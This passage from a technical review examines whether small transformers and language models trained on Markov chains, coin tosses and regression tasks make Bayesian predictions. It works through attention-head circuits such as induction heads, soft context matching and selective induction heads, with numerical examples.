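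The pooled experiment comes closest to a choice between hypothesis classes. Each sequence came from one of three families with 64 tokens: a product source with a fixed pairing, a uniform-base source or a shared-base source. The network received no label identifying the family. The ideal predictor weights the three families' predictions by their posterior probabilities, as it does with Markov orders. The families also overlap, since the uniform-base family can produce any chain that the product family can, given that all probabilities are positive.

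After four tokens, two-layer networks had gaps of 0.020 and 0.019 bits in the two runs, and four-layer networks with the same training had gaps of 0.005 and 0.003 bits. Feder and Urbanke also calculated that, over the first four predictions, the ideal predictor loses a total of 0.176 bits compared with a predictor that knows the family. The two-layer networks lost 0.209 and 0.212 bits, so most of their early loss was unavoidable.

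This is good evidence that a transformer's output can follow a mixture over classes, but mostly for very short prompts. The exact sums become too large to compute after a few tokens, and the Bayesian values for longer prompts are estimates on only 64 sequences per family.

### Four predictions outside the learning curve

A network could match the ideal predictor's average loss on familiar sequences and still respond differently when something changes. Feder and Urbanke therefore predicted from the training family alone how networks with fixed weights would behave in four further tests.

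The first is the test with scrambled token labels, for networks trained on product sources with a fixed pairing. A predictor that still reads each token as the old pair will treat its two halves as separate chains, which they no longer are. It therefore has some regret on every token, however long the prompt gets. To calculate this lasting regret, Feder and Urbanke summed the two halves' average uncertainties about their next values, each given only that half's current value, and subtracted the average uncertainty about the next pair given the whole current pair. For strongly concentrated sources, this gives the predicted value in the first row of the table below. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's regret was 2.299 bits, which is still slightly above this limit and closer than the limit is to the transformer's regret. The network thus kept making the mistake that the ideal predictor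 for its training family would make.

The second test changes the source after 256 tokens by giving one or both halves of the pair a new transition table. Since the losses for the two halves add up, changing both should add twice as much loss as changing one.

The third concerns predictions made when the current token has never appeared before. Transitions from other tokens are still informative in a shared-base source, because all lists favour the same tokens, but not in a uniform-base source.

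In the fourth, Feder and Urbanke trained one network on ordered sequences and another on shuffled ones. Shuffling preserves how often each token occurs but not which token follows which. The difference in loss between the two networks measures how much the first gains from token order, for instance by copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

| Test | Predicted (bits) | Transformer (bits) |
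|---|---|---|
| Scrambled labels: lasting extra loss per token | 2.237 | 2.309 |
| Two new transition tables: added loss per token | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Token seen for the first time, shared base: gain over uniform | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Token seen for the first time, uniform base: gain over uniform | 0 | below 0.0005 |
| Token order, after 64 tokens at depth 3: gain | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The agreement is impressive, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. The 0.345 is twice the transformer's own added loss after one change, so that row tests only whether the added loss doubles. Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that handles the two halves separately and symmetrically would pass this test. Both figures in the last row have standard errors of nearly 0.03, so their agreement to the third decimal is partly luck.

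The match with scrambled labels was also much looser on short prompts. After 32 tokens, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits above the Bayesian value, and the four-layer networks' regret was about 0.062 bits above it. On coins, a network could do better than the Bayesian predictor. When the bias jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, the network trained on just those two biases had a loss up to 0.174 bits per toss lower than its Bayesian counterpart, which adjusted slowly to the new bias. Outside the training distribution, the ideal predictor therefore approximates the network's behavior well but not exactly.

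Feder and Urbanke do not take these matches as proof that the networks compute a posterior. They hypothesize that attention gathers the necessary counts and that the MLPs turn them into a forecast. Testing this would require comparing attention patterns and activations with the statistics that the Bayesian predictor needs.

### Networks that miss the optimum for their training tasks

The experiments above all drew a new source for every training sequence. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that transformers can depart from the Bayesian optimum when trained on a fixed collection of tasks instead. Each task is a list of eight weights, and a prompt shows up to 16 inputs with noisy outputs calculated from those weights.

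The optimal predictor for such training remembers all the lists and takes an average that favours those that fit the prompt. Ridge regression instead estimates the weights from the prompt alone, which would be optimal if any list could occur. With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks matched the averaging predictor. With more, they moved towards ridge regression. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), further training on the same tasks brought them closer to it. As a result, they did better than the averaging predictor on new tasks but had a higher training loss.

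Too little training does not seem to explain the threshold, which did not move when Raventós and colleagues trained smaller networks for two million steps, four times as long as before. Imprecise storage of the tasks does not seem to explain the networks' performance on new tasks either. The networks did better on those tasks than a version of the first predictor that stored the tasks imprecisely, even when that version was tuned to do as well as possible on new tasks.

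Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues reinterpret this departure in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They compared networks with a memorising and a generalising Bayesian predictor in three settings: regression, classification, and drawing balls from urns. Ridge regression is Bayesian too, with a prior over all possible tasks instead of the tasks in the training set. The networks' outputs were close to those of one predictor or the other, depending on the number of tasks and the amount of training. A weighted average of the two predictors, with weights set by three fitted parameters, reproduced the outputs almost perfectly. In their account, a network learns a less complex strategy even though its training loss is somewhat higher. Gibson and colleagues similarly note that memorising stays ahead of generalising for an ideal predictor, but that architectural limits could reverse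 this when there are many chains to remember.

If the prior can differ from the training distribution, the networks can still be called Bayesian, but the training distribution no longer determines what they will do. One also has to know which prior they ended up with. Feder and Urbanke write that there is no Bayesian predictor to imitate when training data are not fresh draws from a stable class. That goes too far for these regression experiments, because the optimum exists. Raventós and colleagues calculated it, and the networks did not reach it. The conflict doesn't arise in the experiments by Deora and colleagues, because their networks never trained on a fixed set of chains that they could have memorised.

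### Language models and the order of examples

The other well-known evidence against the Bayesian account comes from pretrained language models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of one coin. For such data, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n}).$$

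After n tosses, an ideal predictor must assign the same probability of heads to the next toss as to a toss k steps ahead. Researchers tested whether a model does this by having it generate many continuations of the sequence and looking for drift in the average. The tosses it generates contain no new information about the coin, so they shouldn't shift its prediction on average.

Falck and colleagues tested several models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given 50 real coin tosses, most of the models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 tosses. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 failed clearly. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

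That conclusion holds for a predictor that is certain the order is irrelevant. A Bayesian predictor that also considers order-1 Markov chains would fail the same test slightly, because the last toss affects its prediction for the next toss more than its prediction for 20 tosses later. It is reasonable for a language model to allow for such dependence. The test also has little bearing on networks trained on one known distribution. *Position* (2025), which covers networks trained to make Bayesian predictions from artificial datasets, reports only a slight violation in the first few generated steps and none after that. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) likewise found the drift in language models early in an answer, and tuning the models against it reduced it substantially.

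Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail exact tests of this kind and measure how much prediction accuracy they lose as a result. Given 256 coin tosses, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had an extra loss of 0.020 and 0.011 bits per toss, respectively, relative to a Bayesian predictor. For sequences of four symbols, the extra loss was 0.039 and 0.022. The models' outputs were also closer to the Bayesian prediction than to raw frequencies, most clearly when there were few examples.

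Whether these extra losses are small depends on the comparison. After 256 tosses, a Bayesian predictor is only about 0.003 bits per toss worse than one that knows the coin's bias. The larger model's extra loss is about four times that, and the smaller model's is about seven times. Small networks trained only on coins do far better. Feder and Urbanke measured an average divergence of about 0.00001 bits between their networks and the ideal predictor.

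## Can heads that count patterns produce the preference by themselves?

A network that switches between bigram and tetragram statistics must be able to compute both. Attention heads can do this with simple circuits, and some also rely more on short contexts when long ones are rare. The preference for simple rules may therefore not need a separate selection mechanism. These heads' calculations are simple enough to check this directly.

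### Counting with more than one earlier symbol

The statistical induction head described above computes bigram statistics. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) wrote weights by hand that implement one in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs. They also trained two-layer networks on random order-1 chains, mostly with two or three symbols. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous position and the second layer attended to the positions that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, as in the hand-written version.

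Tetragram statistics take the same two stages, with more copying:

1. Three heads in the first layer attend one, two and three positions back. Every position then holds its own symbol and the three before it.
2. A head in the second layer compares the last three symbols of the prompt with the three symbols before each earlier position. Every agreement adds to the attention score.
3. If the scores are on a large scale, the softmax gives almost all the weight to positions with three agreements, and divides it equally among them.
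4. The head averages the symbols at those positions. If abc ends the prompt and occurred 11 times before, followed by a in 5 cases, the output for a is 5/11.

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proves that this works for any order k with two layers and k copying heads.

Transformers can learn higher-order Markov chains without one copying head per earlier symbol, although early results suggested otherwise. When Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only networks on order-2 chains, networks with three heads per layer came close to the Bayes-optimal loss, while single-head networks did no better than bigram statistics. But Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers for longer and found that two layers with one head each could learn chains of order 4, and three such layers could learn order 8, the highest they tried.

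A single head can replace several by packing the last k symbols into one vector. Suppose the only symbols are a and b, and the head gives the most recent symbol weight 1, the one before it weight 2 and the one before that weight 4. The context abb then becomes (4, 3), where 4 is the total weight on a and 3 is the total weight on b, and bab becomes (2, 5). Each context gets a different vector because every whole number has only one binary form.

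An attention score is a dot product. The dot product of (4, 3) with itself is 25, but its dot product with (7, 0), the code for aaa, is 28, so the matching head would attend more to the wrong context. If the network first rescales every code to length 1, which layer normalisation can do, the scores become 1 and 0.8, and the right context gets more attention.

The construction by Rajaraman and colleagues uses one layer to encode the symbols up to each position, one to encode the symbols before it, and one to compare. Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, saved a layer by having an MLP calculate one code from the other. In the example above, the MLP would double the code for the three preceding symbols, take out the oldest and add the current one. (Their proof uses powers of three instead of two.)

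| Order | Layers | Heads per layer | Parts used besides attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | none |
| any k | 2 | k in the first, 1 in the second | none |
| any k | grows with log k | 1 | none |
| any k | 3 | 1 | MLPs, layer normalisation |
| any k | 2 | 1 | MLPs, layer normalisation |

In the third row, extra layers replace extra heads. One layer collects information from one position back, the next from two and the next from four, so the number of symbols held at each position doubles with each layer.

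Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can't compute tetragram statistics accurately unless its width or number of heads grows almost in proportion to the prompt's length. For two-layer networks without MLPs or layer normalisation, they proved that exact matching of k symbols needs at least k − 2 heads in the first layer. The second proof assumes that first-layer attention depends only on position. They observed that this held closely for order 1 and less closely for higher orders.

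Trained networks show signs of the packed code. When Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer, single-head transformer on order-3 chains, first-layer attention increased from one position back to three positions back, then dropped to zero. The code requires this pattern, but an attention map doesn't prove that later parts of the network use the code as the construction does.

### Having both counts is not the same as choosing

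All these results are about chains of one known order. A network trained on orders 1 and 3 could use two second-layer heads that read the same copied symbols, with one head comparing only the last symbol and the other comparing the last three. Each head adds its output to the residual stream through a fixed matrix, so if the matrices pass on 60% of the bigram prediction and 40% of the tetragram prediction, they do so on every prompt.

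The final softmax complicates this a little because it turns sums into products. If the stream holds the logarithms of the two predictions, the sharper prediction has more influence. Suppose there are three symbols, and one of them has probability 0.4 under bigram statistics and 0.9 under tetragram statistics, with the other two sharing the rest equally. The plain average is 0.65, while averaging the logarithms and applying the softmax gives 0.71. But a sharp prediction is not good evidence of the source's order. If a context has occurred only once, the raw tetragram statistic gives probability 1 to whatever followed it, so adding logarithms would favour the long context when its estimate is least reliable.

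The construction in the appendix of Deora and colleagues collects the statistics for every context, not only the current one.

The construction starts with a vector at each position, divided into three blocks with one entry per symbol. The first and middle blocks hold the current symbol, and the last block is empty. The first layer adds the previous symbol to the middle block. Each second-layer head corresponds to one symbol v. The head subtracts the first block from the middle block, which leaves the previous symbol, and attends equally to all positions where that symbol is v. It then writes the average of the current symbols at those positions into the last block.

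On the prompt

a b a c a b

the head for a attends to the b, the c and the second b, since each of them follows an a. Its output is 2/3 for b and 1/3 for c. The heads for b and c each give a probability 1. With V symbols, V heads produce the complete table of order-1 probabilities, whatever the last symbol is. For order s, the same method takes V^s heads.

Of the four operations that an exact implementation needs, this supplies the statistics for each class. It leaves out the score, the comparison and the weighted prediction. Deora and colleagues call the table the building blocks of the log-likelihood, which is right, but the table alone does not determine it. For order 1, the log-likelihood of the best-fitting chain is

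$$\sum_v N(v)\sum_u \hat p(u\mid v)\,\log \hat p(u\mid v),$$

where N(v) is the number of times that any symbol followed v. Attention heads output averages, and an average doesn't contain N(v). The head for c outputs the same thing whether a followed c once or a hundred times. Other heads would have to supply those frequencies. The network would then have to take logarithms, multiply, add up, correct for complexity, do the same for order 3, and use the difference to weight the two predictions. MLPs could approximate each step, but the construction contains none of them.

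Trained networks also don't need so many heads. Deora and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with only one head in the second layer, on orders 1 and 2 and on orders 1 and 3. They report that these networks still inferred the order, although on order-3 prompts their output was further from tetragram statistics than that of deeper networks. One head returns one average at the last position and cannot keep 27 lists of probabilities separate, so these networks aren't implementing the construction in the appendix.

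### Softer matching blends the orders

The heads described so far match contexts exactly because the scale of their attention scores is very large. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out what the same circuit computes when the scale is moderate. The circuit then also gives some attention to contexts that match the current one at only some positions.

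They describe each earlier position by its match mask M, the set of places at which the context before that position agrees with the current context. For k = 2 there are four possible masks: both symbols agree, only the more recent one does, only the older one does, or neither does. Let N_M be the number of earlier positions with mask M, and N_M(m) the number of those that hold the symbol m. The circuit gives m the probability

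$$\frac{e^{\kappa}/V+\sum_M e^{\beta_M}N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_M e^{\beta_M}N_M},$$

where β_M is the sum of the scales β_r for the places r that agree. The terms with κ are present only if the prompt begins with a special token.

Take k = 2 with the same scale β for both places and no special token. Suppose the current context occurred once before, and a followed it. Ten other positions follow a context that agrees in one place, and four of them hold a. Another 40 positions follow a context that agrees in neither place, and ten of those hold a. The probability of a is then

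$$\frac{e^{2\beta}\cdot 1+e^{\beta}\cdot 4+10}{e^{2\beta}\cdot 1+e^{\beta}\cdot 10+40}.$$

| β | Weight of an exact match | Weight of a one-place match | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 55 | 7.4 | 0.56 |
| 10 | about 490 million | about 22,000 | nearly 1 |

At β = 0 the head ignores the context and returns the overall frequency of a, 15 in 51. At β = 10 it returns the trigram statistic, which is based on a single occurrence. At β = 2 it returns a value between the two.

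D'Angelo and colleagues show that the compromise mixes predictions of different orders. An exact match also counts as a match on each symbol alone, and every position matches the empty context. With these overlapping counts, the circuit gives order i a share proportional to (e^β − 1)^i times the number of matches on i symbols. In the example with β = 2, the two-symbol context gets 24% of the weight, the one-symbol contexts 46% and the overall frequencies 30%. If there were ten exact matches instead of one, and the same numbers of positions matching only one symbol or neither, the two-symbol context would get 62%.

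Language modellers used similar methods long before transformers. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes n-gram predictions of several orders in fixed proportions, and Katz back-off uses the longest context that has occurred. The attention circuit mixes predictions in proportions that depend on the prompt, and when β is large it also behaves like Katz back-off. If the two-symbol context in the example had never occurred, β = 10 would give a probability of 0.40, the same as the one-place matches give. Unlike these two methods, the circuit also counts contexts that match only on the older symbol.

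So matching heads are, in a sense, biased toward short contexts. When long matches are scarce, shorter ones dominate the prediction, even without a component that selects for them.

### Pseudo-counts from the first token

The special token offers another way to deal with scarce data. Many transformers place a beginning-of-sequence token before every prompt, and a head can give it a fixed attention score κ. D'Angelo and colleagues make its value vector the same for all V symbols, so attending to it adds an equal amount to each symbol's count. With β very large and κ set to kβ + log(αV), the circuit's output is

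$$\frac{N(m)+\alpha}{N+\alpha V},$$

where N and N(m) now count exact matches only. If there are five symbols and α = 1, the probability of a in the example is 2/6, or 0.33, where hard matching alone gave nearly 1.

For uniform priors, this is exactly the ideal prediction within one class. The special token therefore lets an ordinary counting head produce the smoothed statistics that Bayesian model averaging combines. This smoothing pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities rather than towards the prediction of a shorter context, so it does not favour order 1 over order 3.

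### What trained networks learn to do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested their account on order-2 chains with five symbols. They compared the hand-built circuit with trained disentangled transformers, which have only attention layers and concatenate layer outputs instead of adding them. They also trained a standard two-layer transformer with an MLP and layer normalisation. Training lasted a million steps, and the loss was computed only on the final prediction.

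On chains whose lists of probabilities are independent of each other, hard matching at β = 100 did badly on short prompts without the special token, as expected of raw counting. With β set for softer matching, the hand-built circuit approached the Bayes-optimal predictor. The trained network behaved the same way, spreading its attention over partial matches. With the special token, even hard matching was close to optimal, and the trained network attended to exact matches and the special token instead of partial matches.

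They also used a hierarchical prior, under which contexts that end in the same symbol have similar lists. The list for a two-symbol context varies around the list for its most recent symbol, as if that shorter context had already supplied five observations. Partial matches are informative under this prior, and the networks kept using them even with the special token. A hand-built circuit in which only β₁ and β₂ were trained predicted about as well as the fully trained networks, and all of them clearly beat the baselines that add a fixed count. The learned scale was larger for the most recent symbol than for the older one, which fits a prior that makes contexts with the same most recent symbol similar.

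This is good evidence that small trained networks match contexts softly, but it has some gaps. It comes from predictions, weights and attention patterns, not from interventions on the circuit. In the disentangled network trained without the special token, the first-layer heads already copied the right symbols when training began, so only the second layer had to learn its part. For the hierarchical chains, the optimal prediction has no simple formula, so the network was compared with other estimators instead.

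A symmetry argument explains the matching itself. If relabelling the symbols leaves the training distribution unchanged, and the starting weights have the same symmetry, idealised gradient descent preserves that symmetry. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that, once the copying heads are in place, the second layer's content-based scores can depend only on which symbols are equal. The proof does not determine β, and they leave open which values are best under the training loss.

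### One fixed β cannot serve two orders

Every chain in those experiments had order 2, so the networks never had to choose an order. Under the hierarchical prior, the short context counts as much as five observations in every training sequence, so one compromise between the short and long contexts can work reasonably well for all of them. In the mixture that Deora and colleagues used, no single weight suits every sequence. Contexts ending in the same symbol have identical next-symbol probabilities in an order-1 sequence and unrelated ones in an order-3 sequence, so a good predictor has to pool those contexts on some prompts and treat them separately on others.

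Their mixture of orders 1 and 2 shows what happens with a fixed β. A typical prompt of 200 symbols might end in cb, with 22 earlier occurrences of cb and another 44 of b after some other symbol. Let β₁ be so large that only these 66 positions matter. The share of the prediction that comes from cb is then

$$\frac{22\,e^{\beta_2}}{22\,e^{\beta_2}+44}.$$

At β₂ = 0 the share is one third, and the output is the bigram statistic. As β₂ grows, the share approaches 1 and the output approaches the trigram statistic. The output is halfway between the two statistics at β₂ ≈ 1.4, where the share is two thirds.

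The formula doesn't depend on which order produced the prompt. Suppose in one prompt a follows b half the time, regardless of what came before b. In another, a follows 20 of the 22 occurrences of cb but only 3 of the 44 other occurrences of b. The ideal predictor would treat the second prompt as strong evidence for order 2, but the head gives cb the same share in both prompts, because its attention depends on how often contexts occurred, not on whether the longer context made the next symbol easier to predict.

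The networks of Deora and colleagues were closest to bigram statistics on order-1 prompts and to trigram statistics on order-2 prompts. A head with a fixed β₂ would be closest to the same rule on both kinds of prompt whenever the match counts are the same, so it could do well on one kind or moderately on both. With β₂ = 2, for example, about 79% of the prediction would come from cb. On an order-1 prompt, the estimate would then be about as noisy as an equal average over 34 occurrences, although 66 relevant ones are available. On an order-2 prompt, the remaining 21% would come from contexts with unrelated lists.

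The control experiment also suggests that soft matching doesn't explain the whole preference. Soft matching relies on short contexts to compensate for scarce data, even in networks trained on a single order. If this reliance fully explained the preference, the networks trained only on order-3 chains should have shown the preference too, but they did not.

### Letting β change with the length of the prompt

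A scale that varies from position to position is more flexible. D'Angelo and colleagues derived an approximate rule for it by asking which β makes partial matches contribute, on average, the same pseudo-count α as the ideal predictor for a single order:

$$e^{\beta}\approx 1+\frac{V}{(1+\alpha V/E)^{1/k}-1}.$$

Here E = (T − k − 1)/V^k, roughly the expected number of exact matches in a prompt of T symbols. For their chains, with k = 2, V = 5 and α = 1, this gives β ≈ 1.6 at 32 symbols, 2.0 at 64 and 4.4 at 1,024. Shorter prompts contain fewer exact matches, so partial matches should count for more. The derivation treats contexts as independent and equally common. D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that this is coarse for orders above 1, but it was accurate enough to bring the hand-built circuit close to the optimum.

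The rule adjusts β to the amount of data but not to the order of the source, so two prompts of 300 symbols get the same β even if one comes from an order-1 chain and the other from an order-3 chain. As an order-1 prompt grows, the rising β wrongly moves the output towards the longest context, whereas the ideal mixture puts more weight on the short one. It is also unclear whether one trained network would follow such a schedule. For the hierarchical chains, D'Angelo and colleagues trained separate networks at nine lengths from 32 to 1,024, so each could learn the scale that suited its own length.

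For soft matching to produce complexity selection, β would have to depend on evidence about the order. Earlier layers could in principle arrange this by making the query at the last position stronger or weaker on different prompts, since the scale of the scores depends on that query. A single matching head could then produce bigram statistics when the scale for the older symbols is small and tetragram statistics when it is large. But the earlier layers would already need some measure of the evidence, and soft matching doesn't explain how they would get it.

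The two-layer networks with one matching head have little room to compute such a measure, because their first layer works on the raw symbols, before any head has matched contexts. A first-layer head that attends equally to all positions could still measure symbol frequencies, which are a crude clue to the order. In the mixture of orders 1 and 3, these frequencies should tend to be more even on order-3 prompts, because they average over 27 lists of probabilities instead of three. The last MLP might also correct the blend after the matching head has produced it. Deora and colleagues report only the outputs of these networks, so both explanations remain open.

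A shortcut based on symbol frequencies would work on typical prompts but fail on an order-1 prompt whose symbols are equally common. Deeper networks could use a more reliable method, such as a circuit that adds up how well each order has predicted the prompt so far.

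## Is there a circuit that scores rival hypotheses and picks one?

Small transformers do learn a circuit that scores rival hypotheses and picks one, but in a task where the hypotheses are equally simple. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) trained networks on sequences in which each symbol depends on exactly one earlier symbol, a fixed number of steps back, called the lag. A lag-1 sequence is an ordinary order-1 chain. In a lag-2 sequence, the symbols at odd positions and those at even positions form two independent chains.

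All sequences share one table of transition probabilities, P, so the network can learn P in training and store it in its weights. Only the lag changes between prompts, and the network has to infer it.

If a network instead treated every prompt as a high-order chain and counted contexts, most contexts would occur once or not at all. With five symbols and lags up to 3, there are 125 possible three-symbol contexts, and the prompts were only 128 symbols long.

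### Score, add up, copy

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion wrote down weights that solve the task in a disentangled transformer with three attention layers. For example, the lags could be 1, 2 and 3, and the prompt could have ten symbols.

**Layer 1 scores the lags at each position.** The head at position i attends to the three positions before it, and its attention score for the position k steps back is log P(x_i | x_{i−k}). The softmax exponentiates these scores and rescales them to sum to one, so the attention weight is

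$$\tilde p_{i,k}=\frac{P(x_i\mid x_{i-k})}{\sum_{l}P(x_i\mid x_{i-l})}.$$

This normalised transition probability is lag k's share of the credit for the symbol at position i. The head also copies a label for each position it reads, so the residual stream holds each of the three shares in a separate slot for the position it came from.

**Layer 2 adds up the shares.** The construction divides the positions among several heads so that no slot receives two entries within a head. One head reads positions 10, 7 and 4, another reads 9 and 6, and a third reads 8 and 5. A plain average over all positions would mix up the lags, because position 9 puts its lag-1 share in the slot for position 8, and position 10 puts its lag-2 share in the same slot. Using all the evidence this way takes as many heads as there are lags.

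**Layer 3 copies a symbol.** The eleventh symbol depends on position 10 if the lag is 1, on position 9 if it is 2 and on position 8 if it is 3. The last head attends to these three positions and gives lag k the weight

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{\exp\left(\frac{\beta}{T-\hat k}\sum_{i=\hat k+1}^{T}\tilde p_{i,k}\right)}{\sum_m\exp\left(\frac{\beta}{T-\hat k}\sum_{i=\hat k+1}^{T}\tilde p_{i,m}\right)},$$

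where T is the prompt's length, k̂ is the largest possible lag and β sets how sharply the head prefers the leader. The output layer looks up the copied symbol in P to get the prediction.

This last head, the selective induction head, uses evidence from the whole prompt to find the position to copy from, whereas a plain induction head finds it by matching the current token.

### How the score departs from Bayes' rule

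Bayes' rule would weight each lag by the probability it gives to the whole prompt, so the log odds between two lags would be a sum of differences in log-probability. The circuit averages shares instead of summing log-probabilities.

Suppose there are two states, each state repeats with probability 0.9, and the lag is 1 or 2. If the two previous symbols are equal, both lags make the same prediction, so the next symbol gives no evidence about which is right. If they differ, one lag gives the next symbol probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. That symbol then moves the Bayesian log odds by log 9, or about 2.2, and the circuit's summed score by 0.8, the difference between the shares of 0.9 and 0.1.

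If a prompt has 20 scored steps, and 9 of the 10 informative ones favour lag 1, the net evidence for lag 1 is eight steps, so the Bayesian odds are 9⁸, about 43 million to 1. The average shares are 0.66 for lag 1 and 0.34 for lag 2. With β = 10, the difference of 0.32 becomes 3.2, and lag 1 gets a weight of 0.96.

If the prompt were twice as long with the same proportions, the Bayesian log odds would double but the circuit's weight would stay at 0.96. A fixed β can therefore give a weight far from the Bayesian posterior. When the true lag is 1, the state rarely changes and only about one step in ten is informative, so the average gap settles near 0.064. With β = 10, the weight on lag 1 would level off at about 0.65 however long the prompt became.

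A larger β fixes this. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion set it to 100 in their construction and found that trained networks also learned large values. The weight in the example then levels off at 0.998. But β = 100 also causes overconfidence early on, because each informative step counts for more than Bayes' rule allows until about 36 steps have been scored.

Shares also differ from log odds in how much a surprising symbol changes them. If lag 1 gives a symbol probability 0.001 and lag 2 gives it 0.5, the log odds move by 6.2, nearly three times as much as in an ordinary informative step. The circuit's score moves by 0.996, compared with 0.8 in the ordinary step. No single symbol can move the score by more than 1, even if one hypothesis rules that symbol out completely.

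The circuit finds the right lag on long prompts only if the true lag has the highest average share. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion prove that it does when there are two lags, and when there are more than two if the symbols at the different lags are independent. They check the general case numerically.

### What the trained networks learned

Three-layer networks trained from scratch predicted as well as the construction, and both matched maximum likelihood, which here means predicting with only the lag that makes the prompt most probable. This held for lags 1 to 3, lags 1 to 5, and the unevenly spaced lags 1, 3 and 4. Two-layer networks failed with every tested combination of one or three heads per layer, and adding layers beyond three did not improve predictions.

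With five possible lags, adding heads to the second layer improved performance up to five heads and not beyond, as the construction predicts. But trained networks with a single second-layer head did better than the single-head version of the construction, which has to skip most positions. The trained networks evidently stored the shares more densely, in a way that D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion could not interpret.

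For lags 3, 5 and 7, the attention maps of the trained networks' first and third layers looked almost the same as in the construction, and first-layer attention followed the logarithms of P. The second layer showed the expected diagonal stripes but in a different arrangement, probably because there are many ways to collect the shares without mixing them.

This is good evidence for the circuit's first and last steps, and weaker evidence for the addition step between them. The evidence comes from attention maps and predictions, not from interventions that change a lag's score and check whether the copied position also changes.

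The lags also don't differ in complexity. Lag 3 looks further back than lag 1, but the model doesn't have to estimate any probabilities from the prompt for either, because P is in the weights. The marginal likelihood of each lag is therefore just its likelihood, so the automatic penalty on larger classes never arises. The classes aren't nested either, since a lag-1 chain is not in general a lag-3 chain.

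### When every symbol picks its own lag

The same weight formula appears in a different task, from D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*. There the source draws a new lag for every symbol, with probabilities w₁, …, w_m that stay fixed within a sequence, and the network has to estimate these probabilities. The table P is again the same for all sequences.

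The ideal predictor uses the average of each w_k under the posterior, but the integral has no closed form. Mirror descent offers an approximation. It is a variant of gradient descent for numbers that must sum to one: each step multiplies every number by the exponential of its gradient times a step size η, and then rescales. Starting from equal proportions, one step on the log-likelihood gives

$$\hat w_k\propto\exp\Big(\eta\,m\sum_i\tilde p_{i,k}\Big).$$

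This formula is identical to the one for the selective induction head's shares when ηm equals β divided by the number of scored steps.

D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that, when the evidence is weak, one mirror-descent step with step size η = 1/(m + 1) agrees with the Bayesian average to first order. In the two-state example, the exact average after one informative step for lag 1 is 0.633, and the mirror-descent estimate is 0.630. After the ten informative steps above, the exact average is 0.86, but the same step size would give 0.99. For longer prompts, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/T, which an attention head does automatically because it averages.

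So averaging is a drawback when one lag holds for the whole prompt and an advantage when the lag keeps changing. The 20-step prompt shows how far apart the two tasks are:

| What the source does | Ideal weight on lag 1 | β that reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one lag throughout | 0.99999998 | 55 |
| Draws a lag for each symbol | 0.86 | 5.7 |

The paper also simplifies the circuit. The first layer labels each share by its lag rather than its position, so lag-1 shares always land in the same slot. One second-layer head can then average over all positions without mixing shares from different lags, and the circuit needs only one head per layer. D'Angelo and Flammarion report that trained three-layer networks matched this construction in their predictions, attention patterns and learned transition table. Deeper networks did about as well as several steps of mirror descent, which come closer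 to the Bayesian average on long prompts. Running the steps to convergence would be worse, because it leads to the maximum-likelihood proportions.

The network still only estimates proportions within one class and does not choose between a simpler class and a more complex one. A single lag is a special case of a mixture of lags, but exact single-lag sources have zero probability under the training distribution.

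### A circuit whose attention is the posterior

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets much closer to exact Bayesian averaging. In its task, a prompt consists of several example sequences of equal length. The symbol at each position depends on the symbol at one earlier position, called its parent, and the parents are the same in every example. For instance, position 7 might depend on position 2, and position 8 on position 5. The network must infer the parents from the complete examples and use them to predict a new one. As before, all prompts share one transition table.

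If every earlier position is equally likely in advance, the posterior for h′ being the parent of h after L examples is

$$p(h'\mid X)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(x_h^{l}\mid x_{h'}^{l})\Big),$$

where the superscript numbers the examples.

Two attention layers can compute this exactly, in the limit of sharp first-layer attention. The first layer has one head per example, and each head copies the symbol at the same position in its example. Each position of the new sequence then holds a list of the symbols seen at that position so far. In the second layer, the dot product between the lists at positions h and h′, with log P in between, is the sum in the formula. The softmax turns these sums into posterior probabilities, and the head copies each candidate parent's symbol to the output, weighted by its posterior probability.

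This construction avoids both distortions of the selective induction head. The dot product adds log-probabilities instead of averaging shares, so each informative comparison in the two-state example would count for the full 2.2. However, the construction needs one first-layer head for every example.

Wei and colleagues also looked for the computation in the trained weights. Adding a constant to a column of the relevant block raises the scores of all candidate parents equally and leaves the attention unchanged, so the block only needs to match log P up to a constant per column. After allowing for these constants, the average error per column was below 0.05. In a network with 20 symbols it was 0.028, compared with 0.35 when the constants were ignored. The second layer's errors in picking parents approached those of exact Bayesian averaging, and stayed close when the number of examples differed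 from training.

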